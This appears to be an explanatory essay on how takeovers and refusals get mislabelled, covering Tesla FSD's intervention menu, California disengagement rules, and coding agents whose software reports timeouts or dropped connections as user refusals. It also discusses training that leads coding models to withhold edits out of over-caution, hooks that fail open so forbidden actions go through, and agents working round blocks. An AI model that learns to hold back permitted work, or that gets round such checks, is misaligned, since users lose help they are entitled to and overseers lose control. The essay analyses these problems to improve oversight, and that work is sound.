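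MIT research on older systems suggests that many takeovers have little to do with danger. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, by Lex Fridman and colleagues, covers 18,928 occasions on which drivers disengaged Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which they used for 34.8% of their miles. The researchers identified 8,729 "tricky situations", or challenging road scenarios. Assuming no disengagement involved more than one of these, about 54% involved none. That figure is only a rough guide to how many were procedural, because a driver may take over on an empty road after the car misses an exit, or take over in heavy traffic without having any complaint about the car.

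American Press' *Study Reveals How Drivers Really Use Automation* (2021) describes another MIT study, which counted an average of 9.98 transfers of control per drive. According to the report, these happened because people preferred to drive, not because they were responding to danger. That probably isn't true of every transfer, but if it is largely true, habit and enjoyment are major causes.

How the car moves after a takeover is a partial clue to why the driver took over. Mulhall, Lenné and colleagues grouped hundreds of takeovers by the car's movement and found similar types with Autopilot and with Super Cruise, General Motors' system: normal, braking, accelerating, evasive and swerving to the right. An evasive manoeuvre suggests danger, but a normal takeover could equally be due to a wrong turn, an arrival or habit. Some takeovers may also be accidental, since *Modeling Driver-Automation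 Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) found, in data from two drivers over 98 trips, that slight movements of the wheel can switch Autopilot off.

### From voice notes to a compulsory menu

Early FSD testers could press an on-screen button to flag a situation that the car had handled badly. According to Tesmanian's *Tesla's Voice Drive Notes in FSD Beta V11*, version 11.3.1 replaced the button for most testers with a voice message that the driver could record to explain the disengagement. Electrek dates the voice notes to 2023 and stresses that they were optional. The prompt disappeared after a few seconds if the driver ignored it.

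Version 14.3.2 introduced a menu with four reasons: Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other. The prompt now stayed on the screen until the driver chose one or recorded a voice note. Within days, Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. Internet Info Agency (2026) explains that drivers had long complained of wrong speed limits, poor routes and directions to the back entrances of buildings, and that the old label mixed these problems with everything else. The change made route complaints easier to find, but it also removed the only option that a driver with no complaint could truthfully choose.

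Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026) reported that by 1 May a smaller menu showed the question "Why did you intervene?" with the options Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical. The menu no longer blocked other controls, such as the climate settings, but drivers still couldn't dismiss it. Electrek's reporter found that it stayed on the screen even after he had parked.

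Tesla kept changing the menu after that. One driver in cybergriz's forum thread *Massive UI bug and workaround* reports that version 14.3.3 added a Parking option. This would suit the owner who wants to back into her garage, but it is ambiguous, because a driver might also choose it when the car has picked a bad space. By mid-June, Tesla had stopped drivers from double-tapping the scroll wheel to close the menu without answering, according to Malik's *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback*. In the September release notes for version 14.3.9, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), Tesla still asks drivers to select a reason.

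### What drivers say they tapped

Several drivers told Electrek that they tapped a random option to clear the screen, because the categories didn't always match their reasons. TeslaMagz reports that many owners choose Preference when they take over to back into a charging space, even if they are happy with the car.

In the forum thread, one driver who likes to choose his own parking spot complains that he has to answer the prompt twice on every outing. Another usually taps Critical or sends an empty voice note by double-tapping the microphone button. A third taps Critical to protest the menu. Cybergriz often doesn't notice the prompt until it gets in the way, and by then has forgotten why he took over. One driver who doesn't object points out that recording a proper voice note takes only a second.

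People who post in such threads are more annoyed than most, and nobody has published a count of false labels. The posts do show that the errors can be uneven, because some drivers choose a label at random while others always use the same one.

An empty voice note harms the data less than a false label because software can detect the silence and discard the note. Blocking shortcuts may therefore make the data worse if drivers who would have sent an empty note tap Critical instead.

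Even an honest answer can be hard to interpret. A driver may choose "Preference" from the menu because she wanted the car to take the other lane, which is an evaluative reason, or because she wanted to drive herself, which is a procedural one.

Version 14.3.3 also added a live count of the miles driven since the last intervention. TeslaOracle's report on the update quotes Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, who fears that people will put off a necessary takeover to keep a streak going. That is mainly a safety concern, but if drivers also tolerate poor driving to protect a streak, a drive without takeovers is weaker evidence that they were satisfied.

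### What Tesla has said about the answers

Tesla has published little about how it uses the labels. In its release notes, it asks drivers to "Help Tesla improve Self-Driving by selecting an intervention reason". Electrek infers that the company wants a cleaner training signal, and TeslaMagz thinks it wants to sort feedback into clearer groups. Both are reasonable guesses. In the same notes, Tesla mentions reinforcement learning on difficult examples from customers' cars, but it doesn't connect those examples to the menu.

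The effect of a false label depends on how Tesla uses it. If engineers watch a recording of each "critical" takeover, a false label wastes a few minutes. If the software treats takeovers as a training penalty, as some robots' software does, false labels could teach the car to avoid good driving. Takeovers for parking all happen near the destination, so the penalties would accumulate there.

Tesla does distinguish one kind of procedural takeover, the accidental kind, without asking the driver. In September 2026 it introduced Automatic Collision Evasion, which can switch FSD on while a person is driving. According to Tesla, as quoted by Electrek, this may happen if the car detects that the driver has "accidentally disengaged FSD". The same detection could supply a reason label for takeovers caused by a knocked steering wheel, though Tesla has not said that it does. If the car misclassified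 a deliberate takeover as accidental, it could turn FSD back on just after the driver had turned it off.

### Sixteen critical labels, six real emergencies

Suppose that drivers take over 100 times and that 40 of the takeovers are procedural. Another 6 are truly critical, and the remaining 54 are complaints about the route, the car's choices or an uncomfortable ride. Drivers with a complaint label it correctly. Those without one tap at random, so the 40 procedural takeovers spread evenly over the four labels. These numbers are invented, but they show which label suffers most:

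| Label | Real complaints | Procedural takeovers | Total recorded | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 24 | 10 | 34 | 71% |
| Preference | 18 | 10 | 28 | 64% |
| Discomfort | 12 | 10 | 22 | 55% |
| Critical | 6 | 10 | 16 | 38% |

The record shows 16 critical takeovers, but only 6 are real. Each label receives the same number of false entries, so the label with the fewest real entries is the least reliable. Here that is Critical, the label that matters most for safety. If all 40 drivers tapped Critical to clear the screen, only 6 of the 46 critical labels (13%) would be correct. If they all tapped Preference, as many owners reportedly do when parking, every critical label would be correct, but only 18 of the 58 preference labels would be.

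Tesla could estimate the size of the problem by interviewing a sample of drivers. It could then correct the counts by subtracting ten from each total, but it still wouldn't know which ten of the 16 critical recordings to leave out of training.

A "no fault" option would prevent this problem. If all 40 drivers used it, the record would contain 6 critical takeovers, all of them real, and 40 labelled examples of procedural takeovers. Engineers could use those examples to learn to recognise an arrival or a knocked wheel in the data. The option would work much like the exception flag that researchers proposed for the learning thermostat.

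A "no fault" option would also create a new risk. If it were the quickest way to clear the screen, drivers shaken by a near miss might tap it too. Suppose two of the six did. The four remaining critical labels would all be correct, but the 42 takeovers marked harmless would include two emergencies, and anyone who discarded that group would lose a third of the emergencies. Tesla could reduce this risk by making the option no easier to reach than the others and by checking some of the takeovers marked "no fault".

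Letting drivers skip the question would also keep false entries out of the labels, but it would provide less information. Suppose all 40 drivers without a complaint skip it, and so do half of the 60 who have one. The 30 remaining labels are all correct and include 3 emergencies. The other 70 takeovers have no label, and 30 of those were real complaints, so a skipped prompt can't count as "no fault". Until April 2026, Tesla drivers had a similar option, since they could ignore the prompt and wait for it to go away.

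The driver who complained about answering at every arrival suggested hiding the menu within about 100 yards of the destination. If 30 of the 40 procedural takeovers happen there, the other ten would add an average of 2.5 false entries to each label, and 71% of the critical labels would be real. But a driver who stopped her car from hitting a bicycle in the driveway would then have no menu for reporting it. The car could instead record "near destination" automatically and still let her add a reason.

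### What California counts as a disengagement

California tried to exclude procedural takeovers through its definition of a disengagement. Its rules for companies testing self-driving cars long required an annual report on disengagements. Under the California Code of Regulations, a deactivation of the autonomous mode counted only if a failure of the technology was detected or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. For driverless cars, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required deactivation. Taking over to park at the depot met neither of the conditions for cars with a test driver.

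Planned tests are harder to classify. If a company tells its driver to take over at a particular junction to practise the handover, nothing has failed and safety doesn't require the takeover, so on a literal reading the company doesn't have to report it. But if engineers disable a sensor on purpose to see whether the driver reacts in time, the software detects a real failure, though one the company caused. One company might report this test and another leave it out, and a reader who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that the first had the worse car.

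Someone also has to decide when safety "requires" a takeover. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, says in *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* that companies train safety drivers to disengage whenever they feel at all uncomfortable, so drivers often take over unnecessarily. He adds that teams differ in which takeovers they report. Suppose two companies have identical cars, and each company's drivers take over 100 times in 10,000 miles. If one company reports all 100 and the other reports only the five it judges necessary, the second company's car looks 20 times better.

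Lv and colleagues, in *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, compared the causes of disengagements in seven publicly reported files. Such comparisons depend on how the companies described the causes. Fenwick argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* that the data were misleading because companies lacked guidance on wording, and that the disengagement metric rewarded them for testing in easy conditions. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, said the figures gave no relevant insights into its technology. Waymo was among the few companies whose numbers Templeton considered a sign of real capability, so its criticism seems less likely to be an excuse for poor results.

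California has since changed its approach. According to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, a revised draft of the rules replaced the annual disengagement reports with reports on system failures. Companies testing driverless cars would file these monthly, and those with permits for regular service would file quarterly. The state then adopted new regulations, which Automotive Fleet's *California Adopts Sweeping New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* describes as requiring more accountability from manufacturers. The adopted text, the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines a relevant failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving, including when its performance is degraded or inhibited.

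This definition depends on the car's condition, not on what the person did, so an ordinary arrival or a precautionary takeover doesn't qualify. But it may also exclude some well-founded objections. If every component is working and the software still misjudges a cyclist's speed, the driver has good reason to brake, yet a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

None of this settles what Tesla's customers meant when they took over. The California rules cover systems designed to do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and according to Tesla's release notes, FSD does not make a car autonomous.

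### Replaying the drive without the takeover

A company can estimate what would have happened if the driver had done nothing, instead of asking her for a reason. In a method Waymo has described, engineers load the recorded scene into a simulator, remove the driver's action and let the software keep driving. The simulator also predicts how other road users would have moved. The engineers can then vary the speeds and timings thousands of times to see whether a harmless result depended on luck.

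Waymo applied this method to its driving around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. It listed 47 collisions and minor contacts across its operations with and without a person behind the wheel. Eighteen happened on the road, and the other 29 happened only in simulations where engineers removed the test driver's takeover. By Waymo's estimate, its drivers had prevented more contacts than occurred, though it expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

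Replays could help correct the critical labels in the example. Suppose the simulator predicts a collision or near miss in five of the six real emergencies and in one of the ten false ones. If engineers kept only those six recordings, five would show real emergencies, compared with six of the original 16. They would miss one real emergency, so they would also need to consult the driver's label.

The result can only be as accurate as the simulator's model of other people. If a cyclist stopped because she saw the car brake, the recording doesn't show what she would have done if the car had kept going. An optimistic model would simulate her stopping anyway, which would make the takeover look unnecessary.

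Even a perfect simulator would predict only what would have happened without the takeover, whereas Tesla's menu records why the driver took over. If a driver takes over because the car is following a lorry too closely, the replay may end without a collision, but she still objected to the driving. If the car has turned into the wrong street, the replay may show it reaching the wrong house without an accident. In both cases the replay would show that the takeover was unnecessary for safety, as it would for the owner who wanted to park in her garage. A replay could also show that a purely procedural takeover was necessary. If the garage owner had not taken the wheel out of habit, the car might have hit the gatepost, and Tesla's engineers would want to know that even though she had no complaint to report.

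## Coding agents told that the user refused

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software by editing files and running commands. Tesla has to ask its drivers why they took over, but a coding agent gets an explanation in words whenever something blocks it. That explanation can be false. In 2026, users of Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent built into the code editor Cursor reported that the software had attributed dropped connections, expired timers or restrictive settings to a refusal by the user.

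### How an agent learns that something blocked it

To run a command, the language model in a coding agent writes a request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software decides whether to carry it out. The software then adds the command's output to the model's context, or an error or refusal if the command didn't run. The context is everything the model has to go on when it chooses its next step.

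Suppose an agent asks to run a script that updates a shop's database, and the call comes back without a result. What the agent should do next depends on the cause:

| What happened | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|
| The user thinks the script is wrong | Change it, or ask what is wrong with it |
| The user wants to run it herself | Leave that step to her and keep the script |
| A company rule forbids database changes on Fridays | Wait until Monday, and not look for a way round the rule |
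| The user was away and a timer ran out | Wait, or work on something else |
| The connection failed | Check whether the script ran anyway, then try again |

Only the first cause is an objection to the agent's work. If all five produce the same message, the agent can't tell which response is right. Suppose the user refuses 5% of the calls to some tool, the connection drops on 20% of the rest, and in both cases the agent gets a message that the user refused. When the agent gets that message, the probability that the user did refuse is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2), or about 21%.

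An agent that knew this might try again, which would usually be a mistake. The user loses a few minutes if the agent waits unnecessarily, but she might lose the database if it runs a script she had refused. Correcting the message is safer than training agents to doubt refusals. Some software already separates the causes. Redpanda's vendor documentation, *Agentic Data Plane*, explains that its "Access denied" error means neither that the user rejected the call nor that the outside system failed.

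### Refusals that no user made

In one session in 2026, a developer used Claude Code to test agents hosted on another company's platform. Each test took 30 to 90 seconds and needed an open connection to the platform throughout. Three times, Claude Code returned the message "The user doesn't want to proceed with this tool use", with an instruction to stop and wait, although the developer had not refused anything. Afterwards, Claude Code listed the connection as disconnected, and the platform's records showed that the tests had finished successfully.

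The message was therefore wrong about the outcome as well as the cause. It stated that a rejected action had not taken effect, but the tests had run. An agent that believed such a message about a payment might make the payment again.

The developer was misled too, and at first blamed a dismissed permission prompt. Starting each test with one short call and fetching the result with another solved the problem, because no connection had to stay open for more than a few seconds. The developer suspected an expired login or a limit on idle connections, but didn't establish which.

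Another Claude Code user saw at least five rejections in less than a minute, faster than anyone could have typed them. No dialog had appeared, and the user had switched permission prompts off. Two copies of a plug-in's server were running at once. After the user stopped both and disabled the plug-in, three long tasks ran without a rejection. The user suspected that Claude Code had mistaken the servers' output for typing. The session log recorded each rejection as an interruption by the user, so anyone counting interruptions from that log would have counted these as human.

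A Codex user reported a similar fault in *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls*. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. Calls to one such tool failed with the message "user cancelled MCP tool call" under two settings that restrict what Codex can do, but worked when the user gave Codex full access. The user had also set Codex never to ask for approval, so there was no prompt to cancel. They asked for an error that named the restriction. Without one, people may conclude only that the tool works once they remove the safeguards.

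Cursor users have reported the same problem with timers. In *Tool call ended/ User aborted request*, a user describes waiting too long to approve a command and then seeing the message "User aborted request". An error record in *No running commands keeps timing out* is also titled "User aborted request" and marks the error as one the software should not retry. Neither report shows what text reached the model.

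In a third Cursor report, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a user complained that the agent's questions expired before they could answer. A Cursor employee replied that recent versions no longer skipped questions automatically and that the user's version, from June 2026, should have included the change. To test this, the user left questions untouched, with a partly typed answer, and with an option selected but not submitted. Each time, the questions expired and the agent received the message "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have". The software therefore reported that the user had chosen to skip a question even when they had started typing an answer. The employee passed the results to the engineers.

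These individual reports show that the same kind of false message has appeared in products from three companies, but not how often the fault occurs.

### Sixty seconds of silence

Software can also wrongly treat silence as consent. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user multiple-choice questions, such as which database a new project should use. In applications that other developers build on Claude's agent software, these questions and permission requests go through the same function, which pauses the agent until a response arrives. But for a time in mid-2026, Claude Code itself waited only 60 seconds for an answer to a question before picking one and carrying on, as *make claude code wait for your answer again* describes.

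Thariq, the Claude Code team member who made the change, explained on Hacker News that questions had been unexpectedly holding up long jobs. He apologised for how Anthropic had released the change, saying it should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He hadn't designed the question tool as a safety gate, but he recognised that some users had come to rely on it as one.

Anthropic then changed the default so that questions wait for an answer. Users can still set a time limit, such as one, five or ten minutes, according to Classmethod's *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*. When the time runs out, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected. The setting requires version 2.1.200, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.200* (2026) dates to 3 July. It works only in a person's own settings, so a shared project's settings can't make its members'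 silence count as an answer. Anthropic later made Claude Code deny answers from other programs that set an undocumented timeout field.

Silence may even be evidence against the selected option. One person in the same forum discussion had turned to a second monitor to look up the answer in some documentation, and by the time they turned back, the agent had moved on. People who agree with a suggested option can accept it at once, while those who want something else have to think or type. Suppose 80% of users agree with the suggestion. After a minute, 20% of those who agree and 60% of those who disagree have yet to answer. The probability that a silent user agrees is then

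0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.16 / 0.28 ≈ 57%.

The agent would be wrong more than twice as often as if it had picked the suggested option for every user without asking.

The complaint behind the change was reasonable, though. Even a critic who had written an article about it had come back to jobs that were supposed to run for hours and found them stopped at an early question. Another commenter pointed out that the tool handled requests for authorisation, missing information and preferences, which should not share one timeout. An agent that guesses a file name does little harm, because the user can rename the file later. A third commenter suggested that the agent should always wait before doing anything it can't undo. This might not delay many jobs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled from other companies'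 software were irreversible, although agents may ask about riskier actions than average.

Accidents can also look like consent. Two people in the discussion complained that Claude Code treated a mouse click as an answer or an approval when they only wanted to bring the window to the front.

### Rules that give their own reason

Claude Code has a better way to report procedural blocks. A hook is a command or small program that runs automatically at a fixed point in the agent's work. A developer can set one up for a single project, and a company can impose one on all its staff. The main example in Anthropic's *Hooks reference* is a hook that checks each command before it runs and denies any that contains "rm -rf", which deletes files without asking for confirmation. Claude Code then shows the model the hook's reason, "Destructive command blocked by hook".

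A company with a quarterly audit could write a hook that denies database changes with the reason "Frozen until Monday for the audit; nothing is wrong with the script". The person who writes the rule knows why it exists and records the reason once, so nobody has to fill it in at each denial, unlike with Tesla's menu.

What the model receives depends on how the hook intervenes:

| Event | What the model receives |
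|---|---|
| A hook denies a tool call and gives a reason | The reason |
| A hook blocks a tool call by ending with exit code 2 | The hook's error text, after the names of the event, the tool and the hook's command |
| A hook denies a request for permission on the user's behalf | The hook's message |
| A hook asks for confirmation in an unattended run, and nobody can give it | The hook's reason |
| A hook blocks something the user typed | Nothing; only the user sees the reason |
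| A hook that checks tool calls runs out of time | Nothing from the hook, and by default the call goes on to the usual permission check |

Because of the last case, an action that goes through is not proof that the company's rule allowed it. A forbidden action can also go through if somebody mistypes the path to the hook's program, or if the program ends with exit code 1, the conventional sign of failure on Unix systems. Anthropic warns about both mistakes. For important rules, a company can set the hook to block the action if the hook fails.

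A coding agent can respond better to a denial when it is told the precise reason. In Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. If a hook alters an action after this review, Claude Code may deny it with a built-in message explaining that a hook changed the input after auto mode had reviewed it. The model can then submit the altered version for review. If it were told instead that the user had refused, it would have reason to abandon the action.

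How useful the reason is depends on how somebody words it. "Blocked by company policy" identifies a rule but doesn't show whether the rule has anything to do with the quality of the work. The audit freeze has nothing to do with quality, so the agent should propose the same script again on Monday. The rule against "rm -rf" exists because somebody judged such commands dangerous, so the agent should also be wary of other ways to delete files in bulk. A model that treated both rules as routine procedure might avoid "rm -rf" but delete the files with a different command.

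Hooks also don't explain what people do by hand. When a user stops the agent with a keypress and types nothing, the software can truthfully report that she interrupted it, but not why.

### Why people interrupt Claude Code

In February 2026, Anthropic published the largest set of figures on this question. It took a sample of 500,000 human interruptions from interactive Claude Code sessions and had Claude examine each one, together with the rest of the session. Claude then grouped similar reasons, and the researchers merged some closely related groups. The five they listed differ in what they reveal about the agent's work:

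| Reason for the interruption | Share | Does it count against the agent's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Corrections do; missing context may not |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Excessive work does; hanging may be a technical fault |
| The user had received enough help to go on alone | 7% | Usually not |
| The user wanted to take the next step herself | 7% | Usually not |
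| The user changed the requirements | 5% | No |

The largest group combines two causes that a learner should separate. If the agent uses the wrong function and the user corrects it, she has objected to its work. If she remembers that the company is about to replace its payment provider and interrupts to mention it, the agent may have done everything right given the information it had. But she might also think it should have asked about the provider first, in which case the interruption is partly a criticism.

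The second group is mixed too. Some users stop Claude because they object to its behaviour, for example when it has rewritten six files to fix one typo, while others stop it because nothing has happened for five minutes and may be reacting to an overloaded server.

The last three groups make up 19% of all interruptions. A user who wants to test the program herself is like the Tesla owner who likes to back into her own garage. When the requirements change, however, the agent does need to change what it does next. It should update its idea of the goal without concluding that its earlier work was bad.

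The five groups account for only 68% of interruptions, and Anthropic notes that its list is not exhaustive. If every interruption in the mixed groups and the unlisted 32% was an objection, objections would make up 81% of the total, but the true share could be far lower. A company that trained its agent to avoid every interruption would therefore penalise it for an unknown amount of acceptable work, including at least some of the work in the remaining 19% of cases.

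The classification is uncertain because Claude had to infer each reason from the conversation, which is hard when the user stops the agent and leaves. Claude was also judging complaints about its own work. The researchers couldn't read the conversations to check the results because of privacy rules, but they compared classifications with internal data where they could.

The frequency of interruptions is also a poor measure of quality. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they let Claude act without any approval also rose, from about 20% to more than 40%. According to Anthropic, new users tend to approve each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when necessary. The same objection can therefore be recorded as a denied request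 from a new user and as an interruption from an experienced one. Counting only interruptions would make it look as if the agent served its most experienced users worst.

Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question can bring out missing context before the user needs to interrupt, and the user's reply usually contains some of the reasoning that an unexplained interruption lacks. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or pause at the wrong moments.

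### From one session to all later ones

A false refusal does limited harm if it affects only one session. The agent stops, the user tells it to carry on, and they lose a few minutes. The error is more serious if it outlasts the conversation.

This could happen in long sessions, where Claude Code can condense the earlier part of a conversation into a summary. The summary might keep "the user refused to let me run the tests" but leave out that the refusal came within a second and that the connection was down, details that could have exposed the mistake. According to Anthropic, a hook can add instructions for writing these summaries, so a company could require them to include the stated reason for every block.

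Claude Code also loads files of standing instructions when a session begins. If the agent or its user adds "Don't use the test platform" to one of these files after three false refusals, every later session starts with that instruction. The agent then never calls the platform, so it never finds out that the connection works again. A note such as "The test platform disconnected three times on 4 May; try it again" would do less damage, because it gives the cause and date.

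Training can spread the mistake to other people. Cursor has described training its models on the edits users accept and reject. If the record doesn't include the reason for a rejection, the reason is hidden context, as it is for chatbot ratings. Suppose a company gives a model 1 point for each edit a user accepts, −1 for each rejected edit and 0 for offering nothing. Offering an edit then raises the model's score on average if users accept such edits more than half the time. Now suppose timeouts and faults cause the software to record 20% of edits as rejected, however good they are. An edit that users would accept 60% of the time is then recorded as accepted only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time, so offering it lowers the model's score by 0.04 points on average. The model learns to hold back edits unless users would accept them at least 62.5% of the time.

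A coding model can avoid rejections by proposing nothing, whereas a robot has to keep working. Faults that are reported to the model as rejections therefore make it too cautious, even when they are spread evenly across its proposals.

Rules that apply to one kind of work have a stronger effect. If several large customers require their engineers to make all database changes by hand, the engineers will reject every database edit the agent proposes, and a model trained on pooled rejections may learn to stop proposing them to anyone. That would affect more people than a false note in an instruction file, which affects only the people who use that file.

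Developers could remove procedural rejections before training, but only if the record identifies them. A filter that relied on the label "User aborted request" would keep Cursor's reported timeouts as genuine refusals. Removing everything with that label would also delete cases where users stopped the agent because its work was bad.

Acceptances need the same care. When a user lets an agent act without approval, an action that goes through may be one that nobody looked at. Suppose people reject 30% of a certain kind of edit when they review it, but 40% of these edits go through automatically. Counting the automatic edits as acceptances repeats the silence-as-consent error and lowers the rejection rate in the training data to 18%, which makes the model seem much better than its reviewers think it is.

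Researchers could directly test whether current models separate these causes. The shutdown experiment by Biyani and colleagues measured only whether coding agents stopped. To test interpretation, researchers could block the same database script for each of the five causes in the table at the start of this section. In one condition the message would give the true cause, and in the other it would always attribute the block to the user. The researchers would record whether the agent rewrote the script, tried again, waited or looked for a way round the block, and read any notes it left for later sessions. An agent that understood the difference would, when given accurate messages, rewrite the script only if the user thought it was wrong. Its best option when given false messages would be to ask the user.
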